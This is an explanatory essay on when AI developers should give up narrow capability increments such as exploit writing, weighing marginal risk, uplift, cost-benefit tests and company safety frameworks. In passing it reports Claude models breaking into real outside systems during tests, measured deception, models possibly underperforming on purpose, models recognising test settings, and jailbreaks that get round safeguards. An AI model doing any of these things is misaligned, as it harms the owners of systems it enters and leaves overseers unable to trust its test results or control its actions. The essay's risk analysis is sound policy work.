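# When AI developers should give up small capability gains that carry most of the risk

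## What it means to give up a capability

AI models that write software can complete a function, trace the cause of a crash or translate an old program into a newer language. The strongest can also write exploits, which are code that uses a flaw in a program to take over the machine running it. Most programmers never need a working exploit, while someone who wants to break into other people's computers may need little else. Developers have started to act on this difference. For Claude Fable 5, which went on general release in June 2026, Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding among the uses its safeguards should allow, and exploit development among those they should block.

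If a developer blocks exploit writing, the public version of the model can't help security professionals who routinely write exploits to test their clients' defences. Giving up a capability means deliberately accepting this kind of loss. The developer leaves out, restricts access to, or postpones one part of what a system could do because that part brings most users little benefit and accounts for much of the expected harm. The same choice arises for systems that can design viruses, clone a stranger's voice, or act without approval on material from the open internet.

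### Basic terms

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A capability increment is a narrower piece of performance that a developer can include or leave out while the rest stays roughly the same. It can be a skill (exploit writing), a type of output (speech in a particular person's voice), a tool (a web browser) or a degree of independence (permission to send an email without asking).

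Marginal risk is the expected harm that an increment adds beyond what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference. It covers models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can download. The procedure is to name a threat, work out how much of the harm happens anyway and which defences already exist, and then assess what the model adds and how hard that addition is to defend against. On this account, a language model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds nothing. An image model that anyone can adapt to make sexual pictures of a particular person adds a good deal, because doing the same in Photoshop took some expertise. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse analyses against the procedure and found six incomplete.

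Quantifying marginal risk takes two estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a harmful scenario without language models, largely from historical frequencies, and then estimates how much risk their use adds. The method doesn't work as well for the risk of an AI system escaping human control, because there is no historical rate of such events to use as a baseline.

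Uplift is a similar comparison for a single user. It is how much more that person can do with the model than with the tools and information already available to them. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw at that time would have helped an attacker a great deal because no other tool could find it, but a model that finds it today gives no uplift because every scanner detects it.

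An ability is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, so the request alone does not show which the user intends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Instructions for that work would help a poisoner as well as a pharmacologist. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) attributes the difficulty to missing context, since whether a question is harmless depends on who asks it and why, and AI safety systems currently have no access to that information.

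The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the loss of performance, money or time that comes with making a system safer. The entry on the discussion site LessWrong describes a range from no tax, where the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one, to the maximum tax, where making the system safe removes all of its performance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses, accepting the tax and doing research to lower it. A developer that gives up a small capability gain accepts the tax on one part of performance and keeps the rest. For example, someone who asked Fable 5 to interpret a lab result in its first weeks, and got the answer from a weaker model, lost a little performance this way.

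### Ways to forgo an increment

Developers can give up a small capability gain in several ways, from limiting what the model learns to delaying when people get access. Measures that limit what the model learns tend to make the capability hard to restore, both for a developer who has a change of mind and for the outsiders the developer meant to keep out. Lighter measures spare most users the loss but leave the capability in the model.

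The most thorough way to give up a capability is to keep it out of training. If a developer removes virology papers from the data, the model never learns from them, and vaccine researchers lose as much as would-be attackers do. Both the developer and outsiders would need further training to restore the skill, although Roland and colleagues expect that someone with enough data and computing power could recover part of it even from a filtered model. In a milder version, the developer leaves the data unfiltered but avoids having the model practise the skill, or tries to weaken the skill during training. According to ITPro, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7.

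Developers can also remove a skill from a finished model by training it further, which they call unlearning. Users lose the same thing as with earlier removal, but a developer who has kept the original copy can go back to it at once. Outsiders with access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service can often restore the skill too, by fine-tuning the model (giving it a short round of extra training) on a few examples. Roland and colleagues propose a middle course in which the developer trains each sensitive skill into its own small module and switches that module off for users who should not have it.

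Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests without removing the underlying skill. People whose requests look dangerous lose the use of that skill, whatever their purpose. A developer can relax the refusals with more training, but an outsider needs a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks a model's requests or answers. It either blocks the ones it rates as dangerous or hands them to a weaker model, which is known as fallback. People lose out when their harmless requests trigger the classifier. Some of these false positives are errors, while others fall inside a safety margin of probably harmless requests that the developer blocks on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The developer can easily restore the capability by adjusting which requests the classifier flags. An update in August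 2026 cut Fable 5's biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. This approach requires the model to run on the developer's own computers. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that users of early versions of the downloadable image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

Trusted access reserves the skill for vetted people or organisations. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a version for security research in which classifiers block exploit requests from most users but allow them from authorised researchers. The developer needs a reliable classifier, a system for checking identities, and close logging in case someone steals a researcher's credentials. People who cannot prove who they are, or would rather not have their work logged, do not get access. The developer can add trusted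 users gradually, as Anthropic did in August 2026 with *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Its developer, or the business deploying it, can withhold a tool or require a person's approval before certain actions. This follows least privilege, an old principle of computer security that gives a program only the permissions its task requires. The user gives up time and convenience. Changing a setting usually restores the agent's lost independence, so a user who tires of approving actions can often turn off the safeguard.

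Delay is the lightest measure in one respect, since nobody loses anything permanently, but everyone outside the group of early users goes without during the wait. Anthropic gave the first model of Fable 5's class to a small group of defenders in April 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the public version in June. Staged release is a planned delay that adds users or functions at each step. An unsure developer has some reason to wait, because it can end a delay at any time but, as Kapoor and colleagues stress, cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

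### Two neighbouring questions

Whether to build or release a model at all is a larger decision, because it depends on everything the model does. Kapoor and colleagues state that marginal risk does not settle it, because their framework has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and leaves out what people lose when a model stays unreleased. A developer deciding whether to give up an increment assumes that the rest of the model will be released. If the rest is itself too dangerous, leaving out one part will not make the model safe to release.

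Giving up a skill also doesn't make a model well behaved in general. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to vetted organisations with some safeguards lifted. In automated tests, Anthropic measured a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5, and it expects a similar level in Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. Blocking the hacking skill changed what users could get from the model without changing its dispositions. Good behaviour doesn't make the block unnecessary either, because even a well-behaved model has little means of checking who is asking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on its automated audit, but Anthropic still placed classifiers around its cyber skills.

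### The claim, and four ways it can fail

The claim to test is that risk is often concentrated in a small, separable part of a system's performance, so a developer can remove much of the risk while giving up little capability. Fable 5 provides some support for this. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions the public model performs about as well as Mythos 5. On cybersecurity tests, where the classifiers trigger, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs much like the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore gave up performance in one area and kept the rest, but these figures do not measure how much of the risk this removed.

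**The loss may not be small for every user.** The share of sessions affected is an average over all users, and some of them need the blocked capability for their whole job. Even after the August update, Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model.

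**The capability may not be separable.** Anthropic chose not to deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, as SecurityWeek also reported, but the model gained cybersecurity skill anyway as it improved generally. In a search for flaws in open-source software, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets, against 80% for Mythos 5. The gap was larger in exploit writing. Starting from known crashes in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a full working exploit in 52.4% of trials, against 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 8.8% for the older Opus 4.8. This suggests partial separation, but weaker exploit writing need not slow down an attack that can rely on other skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body whose findings Anthropic reproduces, ran an early version of Opus 5 through simulated attacks on whole networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 against small, weakly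 defended ones.

How easily a dangerous capability can be separated from useful ones probably varies by field. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* suggests that a developer could remove biology from its main model and offer it through a separate, vetted service, but probably could not keep hacking ability out of a capable general model. Spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to one victim, is even harder to separate. Anderljung and Hazell observe that such a message can look just like a marketing email, so the dangerous skill is ordinary good writing.

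**The capability may not be the main source of risk.** In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity, and within hours they had a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules. Someone would still have to make the chemicals to harm anyone, and Anderljung and Hazell think controls outside AI, such as the screening of orders by synthesis companies, probably matter more than limits on the model. Sometimes the risk comes from the model's own actions. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that had internet access by mistake. Cutting off that access would have helped, but vetting users would not have, because no malicious user was involved.

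**The capability may be available elsewhere.** When Anthropic examined a reported way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, it found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it was right to compare Fable 5 with other models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already cheap and accessible. This baseline also changes as developers release new models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind's policy now allows the company to justify a deployment by its marginal risk relative to competitors. If every developer does this, each release can look harmless compared with the previous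 one while the total risk rises.

Different kinds of evidence bear on these four points. Decision theory can identify which quantities a developer should compare, but it doesn't provide their values. Company policies and laws show what developers have promised or must do, which may differ from what they do under competition. Experiments measure how much a safeguard reduces performance, mostly on benchmarks and often on small models. Reports of restricted releases describe real decisions in detail, but nobody can repeat those releases without the restriction to compare the results. Data from deployed systems comes closest to showing whom a restriction hinders and whether it remains effective, but much of it comes from the companies that imposed the restriction.

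## Theory: a cost-benefit test for one developer

The simplest way to decide whether to forgo a capability increment is to compare the benefit users would lose, L, with the expected harm the increment would do, H. H is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible harms. By this test, a developer should forgo the increment whenever L is smaller than H.

That makes restrictions look better than they are. A restriction costs something to run, since classifiers need computing power and somebody has to vet the applicants for trusted access, so the developer must add a running cost, C, to the benefit lost. Some of the harm would also happen without the increment, because attackers have other models, older tools and human helpers. If a is the share that would happen anyway, the increment adds only H × (1 − a), which is its marginal risk. And restrictions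 leak. Some people will find a jailbreak or steal a vetted user's password, so the developer can count only e, the share of the added harm that the restriction actually stops. The developer should therefore forgo the increment when

L + C < H × (1 − a) × e

Both sides need the same unit, such as money, and both should cover everyone who gains or loses, not only the developer.

In an invented example, the full release of a model brings a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 10. Without the increment, the benefit is 97 and the expected harm is 2. The increment supplies 3% of the benefit (L = 3) and 80% of the expected harm (H = 8). If the restriction costs 0.5 to run, the developer loses 3.5 in total by forgoing the increment.

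When attackers have few other sources, so that only 20% of the harm would happen anyway (a = 0.2), and the restriction stops 90% of the rest (e = 0.9), it prevents 8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 5.76 units of harm, and the developer should forgo the increment. When half the harm would happen anyway and the restriction stops only 60% of the rest, it prevents 8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.4 units, and the developer should keep the increment. If rivals also supply half of the benefit in this second case, users can get 1.5 of the 3 lost units elsewhere. The cost then falls from 3.5 to 2.0 units, which is less than the 2.4 units of harm prevented, so the developer should forgo the increment.

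| Invented case | a | e | Cost (L + C) | Harm prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few other sources, tight restriction | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 5.76 | Forgo |
| Many other sources, leaky restriction | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 2.4 | Keep |
| As above, but rivals supply half the benefit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Forgo |

The increment is equally lopsided in every row, so disproportion alone does not determine whether to restrict it, only how good the restriction has to be. Dividing both sides of the test by H shows that (1 − a) × e must exceed (L + C) / H, which is about 44% in the first two rows and 25% in the third. The last row also shows why it is inconsistent, though common, for a developer to argue that attackers could go elsewhere without asking whether ordinary users could too.

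### Harm that would happen anyway

Of the five quantities, a has caused the most argument. Kapoor and colleagues applied their marginal-risk procedure to two threats in 2024. They judged that open models that search software for flaws added little risk, because attackers already had fuzzers (programs that feed software odd inputs until it crashes) and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins. They judged that image models that users could adapt to a particular person added considerable risk, even though a bot on the messaging app Telegram had already made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with cruder techniques. Many of the new models ran on a phone or laptop, which made their spread hard to stop. In the test's terms, a was high for the first threat and low for the second. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also supports looking at marginal risk, because doing so keeps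 measures in proportion to the danger.

Such estimates go out of date quickly. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. They also left malware writing for a separate analysis. A developer who relied on the 2024 judgement today would be using an estimate that predates models such as Mythos 5.

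The answer also depends on what the developer compares the model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, *a* rises whenever somebody releases a risky model, which weakens the case for restricting the next one. Mature industries use relative standards without this problem because they mostly work from a stable baseline. For example, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a European transport rule under which a new system may pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers have no common baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes standards fixed at a past date as the alternative to a moving baseline.

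OpenAI used the marginal-risk argument when it released gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this baseline changes as developers release new models, and that nobody outside the company oversaw the judgement. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without publishing comparable evaluations.

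Even with an agreed baseline, the existence of a similar model elsewhere does not make *a* equal to 1. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines company policies that use competitors' models as the baseline, and lists what would have to be true for misuse risk to stay the same. Attackers would have to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths. The argument that a similar model already exists mostly fails for accidents. If two companies' chatbots give bad health advice, each harms its own users. Loss of control is similar, since two models that each carry a 1% chance of it carry nearly a 2% chance together.

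The marginal-risk argument also faces a moral objection. *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, compares the argument to a laboratory with poor security that learns another laboratory is just as careless. The first laboratory's chance of starting a pandemic is no more acceptable than before. The post also points out that a developer can make any increase in marginal risk look small by taking smaller steps. It further argued that, with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. A commenter gave a counterexample in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system, and whichever system comes first has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 89.28%, and removing one developer lowers it by only 2.88 points, to 86.4%. The post's author accepted the correction.

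The corrected calculation probably weakens the marginal-risk argument more than the original did. Here a is about 97% for each developer, so each could conclude that its own restraint achieves almost nothing, even though the three together produce a catastrophe. Courts have faced cases with the same structure. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, yet some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

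The test should include a because a restriction does little good if attackers can switch to another developer's model. But a measures what one developer can achieve alone, and a low marginal risk is not evidence that the total risk is acceptable. To avoid confusing the two, a developer can run the test twice, once against today's models and once against a fixed pre-AI baseline. If the test favours restriction only against the pre-AI baseline, the capability gain is a reasonable candidate for an agreement between developers to restrict it.

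### Gross disproportion

The test so far gives a unit of cost the same weight as a unit of harm, but British safety law gives harm more weight. In its leading case, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a widow sued after a section of underground roadway collapsed and killed her husband, a miner. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. An employer could leave the risk in place only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

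The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, reads this as a deliberate bias towards safety. In the notation used here, it multiplies the right-hand side by a factor k that is greater than 1:

L + C < k × H × (1 − a) × e

No court has fixed k, and HSE has no formula for it either, though it thinks k should rise with the risk. Its guide to cost-benefit analysis gives rules of thumb that date from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Even k = 2 would change the result in the second row of the table. The restriction there costs 3.5 and prevents harm of 2.4, a ratio of about 1.5, so the developer would have to forgo the increment.

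HSE also refuses to consider whether a particular firm can afford a measure, and it warns that even a practice the whole industry follows may fall short of the law. Both points conflict with how AI developers compare themselves with one another. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) adds that a firm must count reasonably foreseeable harm even if it has never happened. So a developer could not set H to zero on the grounds that nobody has yet caused mass deaths with a language model.

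The rule has critics. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* notes that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 Act that HSE works under. The UK government's *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry* reports that nuclear firms sometimes find it hard to work out what is reasonably practicable and to prove they have done it.

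A more serious difficulty for AI is that the sacrifice in British law is the employer's own, including any productivity it loses. When an AI developer blocks a biology skill, much of the loss falls on users, some of whom may be working on treatments. With k = 10, a death the restriction causes by delaying a drug would count only a tenth as much as a death it prevents, which is hard to defend. An HSE rule helps here: if ventilation protects workers by pumping fumes out onto the public, the employer must subtract the added public risk from the benefit. Under the same rule for AI, k would apply only to the developer's own costs and lost revenue, and the developer would subtract in full any deaths or injuries the restriction causes.

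A bias towards safety also partly compensates for imprecise estimates, and estimates for AI are very imprecise. HSE expects firms to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion changes. In the invented example, the restriction is worthwhile if H is above 4.9 in the first row and above 11.7 in the second. The working estimate was 8, so an error of less than half could reverse either conclusion. Estimates of catastrophic misuse can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For such harms, the test is most useful for identifying which estimate the decision depends on.

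### Rare and enormous harms

When a harm is rare and enormous, H is a tiny probability multiplied by a huge loss. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that price, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in the United States, roughly 340 million people, has an expected cost of about $3.4 billion. A developer cannot dismiss such a risk as negligible, even though it is hard to measure well.

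The Stanford economist Charles Jones has modelled how much risk of this kind is worth accepting in return for economic growth. In the first of two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by a rate g for each year of use and carries a probability δ of ending humanity in that year. Society should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American v is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000. As people get richer v rises, and at some point further growth is no longer worth the danger. Jones sets g at 10%, and freely admits to having made up the values of δ. If δ is 2%, the risk already outweighs the growth (0.02 × 6 = 0.12) and society should stop at once. If δ is 1%, it should continue until v reaches 10.

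How long society runs the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the risk-aversion coefficient is 2 instead of 1, the gains fade faster, and society stops after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

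In the second model, humanity faces the risk only once, when it adopts the technology. With a coefficient of 2, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 7.1%, because wellbeing has a ceiling. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit at 10% growth rises to 29%. Longer lives and extinction risk are in the same units, as Jones puts it, so the value of longer lives does not diminish the way the value of extra consumption does.

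Jones's result matters for how a developer estimates L, even though Jones models AI as a whole and no single increment will bring growth of 10% a year. Convenience and extra income for people who are already well off count for little against a risk to life, while medical benefits count in full. A developer therefore needs a stronger reason to restrict a skill that helps researchers find drugs than to restrict one that saves office workers some time, even if both restrictions affect the same share of users. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. HSE makes a similar adjustment for ordinary accidents because it considers society more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten that kill one each.

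A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), finds that spending on prevention, as a share of consumption, should equal the effectiveness of that spending multiplied by the size of the risk and the value people place on their remaining lives. With deliberately low figures, where 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01%, the risk is 1% and a remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the result is 1.8%. The full model gives 15.8% of GDP a year in its main case and an average of 8.1% over ten million simulations with varied assumptions. All these estimates leave out the value of future generations.

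In about a third of the simulations, though, the best amount to spend was zero, mostly when the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The parameter for how well spending works has the same role as e in the test for a single increment. In that test, a restriction that stops no one is not justified, however large H is.

### The value of waiting

Release is harder to undo than restraint, and the basic test doesn't account for this. In the second row of the example, the restriction prevents 30% of H at a cost of 3.5. If the developer thinks H is equally likely to be 0 or 16, the average is still 8, so the increment still passes the test. But if a trial could reveal H before release, the developer would forgo the increment when H is 16 and come out 4.8 − 3.5 = 1.3 ahead. The chance of that is one half, so learning H before release is worth 0.65. A trial is worth running first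 if its cost, including the benefits users miss in the meantime, is less than that.

The value of waiting is much smaller if the developer can release the increment, watch what happens and withdraw it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that providers of closed models can do this quickly. A closed developer can therefore treat the first months of deployment as part of the trial, provided people could recover from the possible harm, which excludes harms such as a pandemic. This approach is impossible with open weights, and even H can change after release, because outsiders may later fine-tune the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore doubts that a comparison at the moment of release can determine how much harm will follow.

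Jones leaves delay out of both growth models but notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. Jones also cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on transformative technologies, in which partly irreversible costs can justify later adoption. An online extension of Jones's work, *The AI Dilemma*, also finds that pausing is best under some assumptions. This result appeared after its author corrected a coding error in August 2025.

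A developer learns from waiting only if the tests are informative. According to the open-weight framework, frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, which makes testing before release harder. If testing would leave the developer as unsure as before, waiting only postpones the benefit.

### Defenders and outsiders

Some users who lose a dual-use skill would have used it to prevent harm. Software companies search for flaws to repair them, and Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which language models extended the reach of a popular fuzzing tool. A developer can count this lost protection under L or subtract it from the harm prevented, but not both. Including it can easily change whether a restriction is worthwhile. In the first row of the example, the restriction prevents 5.76 units of harm at a cost of 3.5. If it also stops defenders from preventing 2.5 units, the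 net harm prevented falls to 3.26, which is less than the cost. Trusted access is attractive because it returns the skill to many defenders while still withholding it from most attackers, though the cost of vetting raises C.

People other than the developer bear most of H. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, and the developer may lose only some reputation. Suppose that in the first row the developer bears a tenth of the harm. The restriction then saves the developer 0.58 units but loses it up to 3.5, so the developer will keep an increment that society would be better off without. Competition makes this worse. In the third row, where rivals supply half the benefit, society loses only 1.5 units because the users go elsewhere, but the developer loses those users as customers. Jones mentions the "huge externalities" of AI laboratories' decisions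 and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

Making a system partly safer can leave society worse off. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for society to benefit. In an invented example, a system has a benefit of 100, all of which goes to the developer, and an expected harm of 360, of which the developer bears a third. The developer's share of the harm is 120, which exceeds its benefit, so it does not deploy. If leaving out one skill cuts the harm to 240, the developer's share falls to 80 and it deploys, at a net loss to society of 140. Giving up a capability gain helps only if the developer would otherwise have released the whole system, or if what remains benefits society on balance.

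### When safety has a budget

Under the test, a developer should adopt every restriction for which the harm prevented outweighs the benefits lost. Real developers may adopt far fewer. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a 2026 essay by Buck Shlegeris, examines a common way of thinking about this, which plots every way of deploying a model by its safety and usefulness. The best available options form a frontier, along which more safety always means less usefulness. How far a developer moves toward safety along this frontier depends on its safety budget, which is how much usefulness it is willing or able to sacrifice.

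Safety can then improve in two ways. Better techniques push the frontier outwards, so that the same sacrifice gives more protection. For example, a more accurate classifier blocks fewer harmless requests. The developer can also increase the budget, sacrificing more, in the extreme case by not deploying a model at all.

A developer with a fixed budget must also compare any restriction that passes the test with other uses of the same money and goodwill. The restriction in the first row prevents about 1.6 units of harm per unit of cost, and the one in the third row prevents 1.2. A developer that can give up only a little usefulness should choose the first, but should choose neither if closer monitoring would prevent 3 units of harm per unit of cost.

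Shlegeris describes two situations in which developers do choose this way. The first is a "rushed reasonable developer", which has the same values and beliefs as the person who wants more safety but is under pressure to move fast, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it thinks being caught would be disastrous. It picks the most efficient measures without prompting. Becoming more capable can even lead it to spend more on safety, because it has more time to spare, although Shlegeris expects this effect to be weak since advances spread between companies.

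The second situation is "limited political will", in which the developer cares less about the risk, but people who care more have some influence over the developer. For example, employees might threaten to resign, and the company might agree to concessions up to a certain total cost. If the employees choose the concessions, they will pick those that bring the most safety for that cost, so the model still applies.

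The cost-benefit test stops working when the pressure comes from outsiders with other beliefs or priorities, because the developer then chooses the least burdensome way to satisfy them. Outside assessors have to concentrate on points they can justify to their audience. Lawmakers have to name the measures in advance, prefer ones that somebody can verify, and face lobbying over the details. A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would leave developers free to find the least burdensome way to comply, but Shlegeris doubts it would work. He expects companies to run risks of 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than set a cap.

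Restrictions on single skills are prone to this problem because they are easy to see. A journalist or an official can ask a public model for an exploit and see it refuse, but cannot easily check how closely a company watches the agents it runs internally. A company under public pressure may therefore block a skill that attackers can get elsewhere and neglect a less visible measure that would prevent more harm. Shlegeris suggests that people in this position judge measures partly by how feasible it is to get companies to adopt them, and favour techniques that work even when the company is not very sincere about using them.

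## Written rules: company thresholds, law and competition between developers

Few developers publish a calculation of benefits and harms before they restrict a skill, but many publish a safety policy that sets capability thresholds in advance. These thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which specified safeguards become required. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy, including the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean firm Naver.

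A threshold simplifies the decision because the company does most of the weighing once, when it sets the threshold. After that, its staff only have to establish whether a model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are good enough. This is useful when a release date is close and a lot of money depends on it. But thresholds are usually based on danger alone, so a skill that could speed up medical research and a skill that almost nobody needs will trigger the same safeguards if they are equally dangerous.

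Thresholds also leave out most everyday harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A scam that uses a cloned voice to take one family's savings falls far below that.

### What the three leading policies require

OpenAI sets two levels in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. Critical capability could well open a new kind of route to severe harm, one with "no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.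 It is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Equipped with tools but working without human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-protected critical systems in actual use. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks against hardened targets.

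Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI had not worked out those safeguards when it wrote the policy, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" and listed the missing response to Critical capabilities among its gaps.

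OpenAI's framework has no separate rule for a model that may or may not have crossed a threshold. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a crossing looks likely, and its internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper tests. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, testers can use a cautious upper estimate of its ability. OpenAI had to use this discretion in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a model called Astra.

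Later that month OpenAI promised a broader framework covering both training and deployment, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the existing one dates from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI still used the two Critical conditions above when it classified Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026). Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It described a framework for this as work in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for each stage, from sealed-off test environments during research to protections against misuse after release. Version 2, from April 2025, still appears to be the latest edition of the thresholds themselves.

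Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets a Critical Capability Level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". This is much less specific than OpenAI's wording, and two careful testers could easily disagree about whether a model has reached the level. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company needs a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before external release. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind requires these deployment safeguards only for external release, so internal use and further development can continue without them.

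Google DeepMind does more than OpenAI to plan for uncertainty. It sets alert thresholds to identify models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to further analysis and a response plan, which may simply be to raise the alert threshold if the model still looks far from the critical level. The company also has lower, "tracked" levels, including one that applies when, without extra safeguards, it "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement. Google's October 2026 assessment, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, covers both critical and tracked levels.

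Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
- having enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely
- automating the work of top research teams, including AI research

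None of the four thresholds is specifically about hacking, so Anthropic's block on exploit writing in Fable 5 goes further than they require. For known biological and chemical weapons, the company promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first-generation ones, with exemptions for trusted users. For new weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

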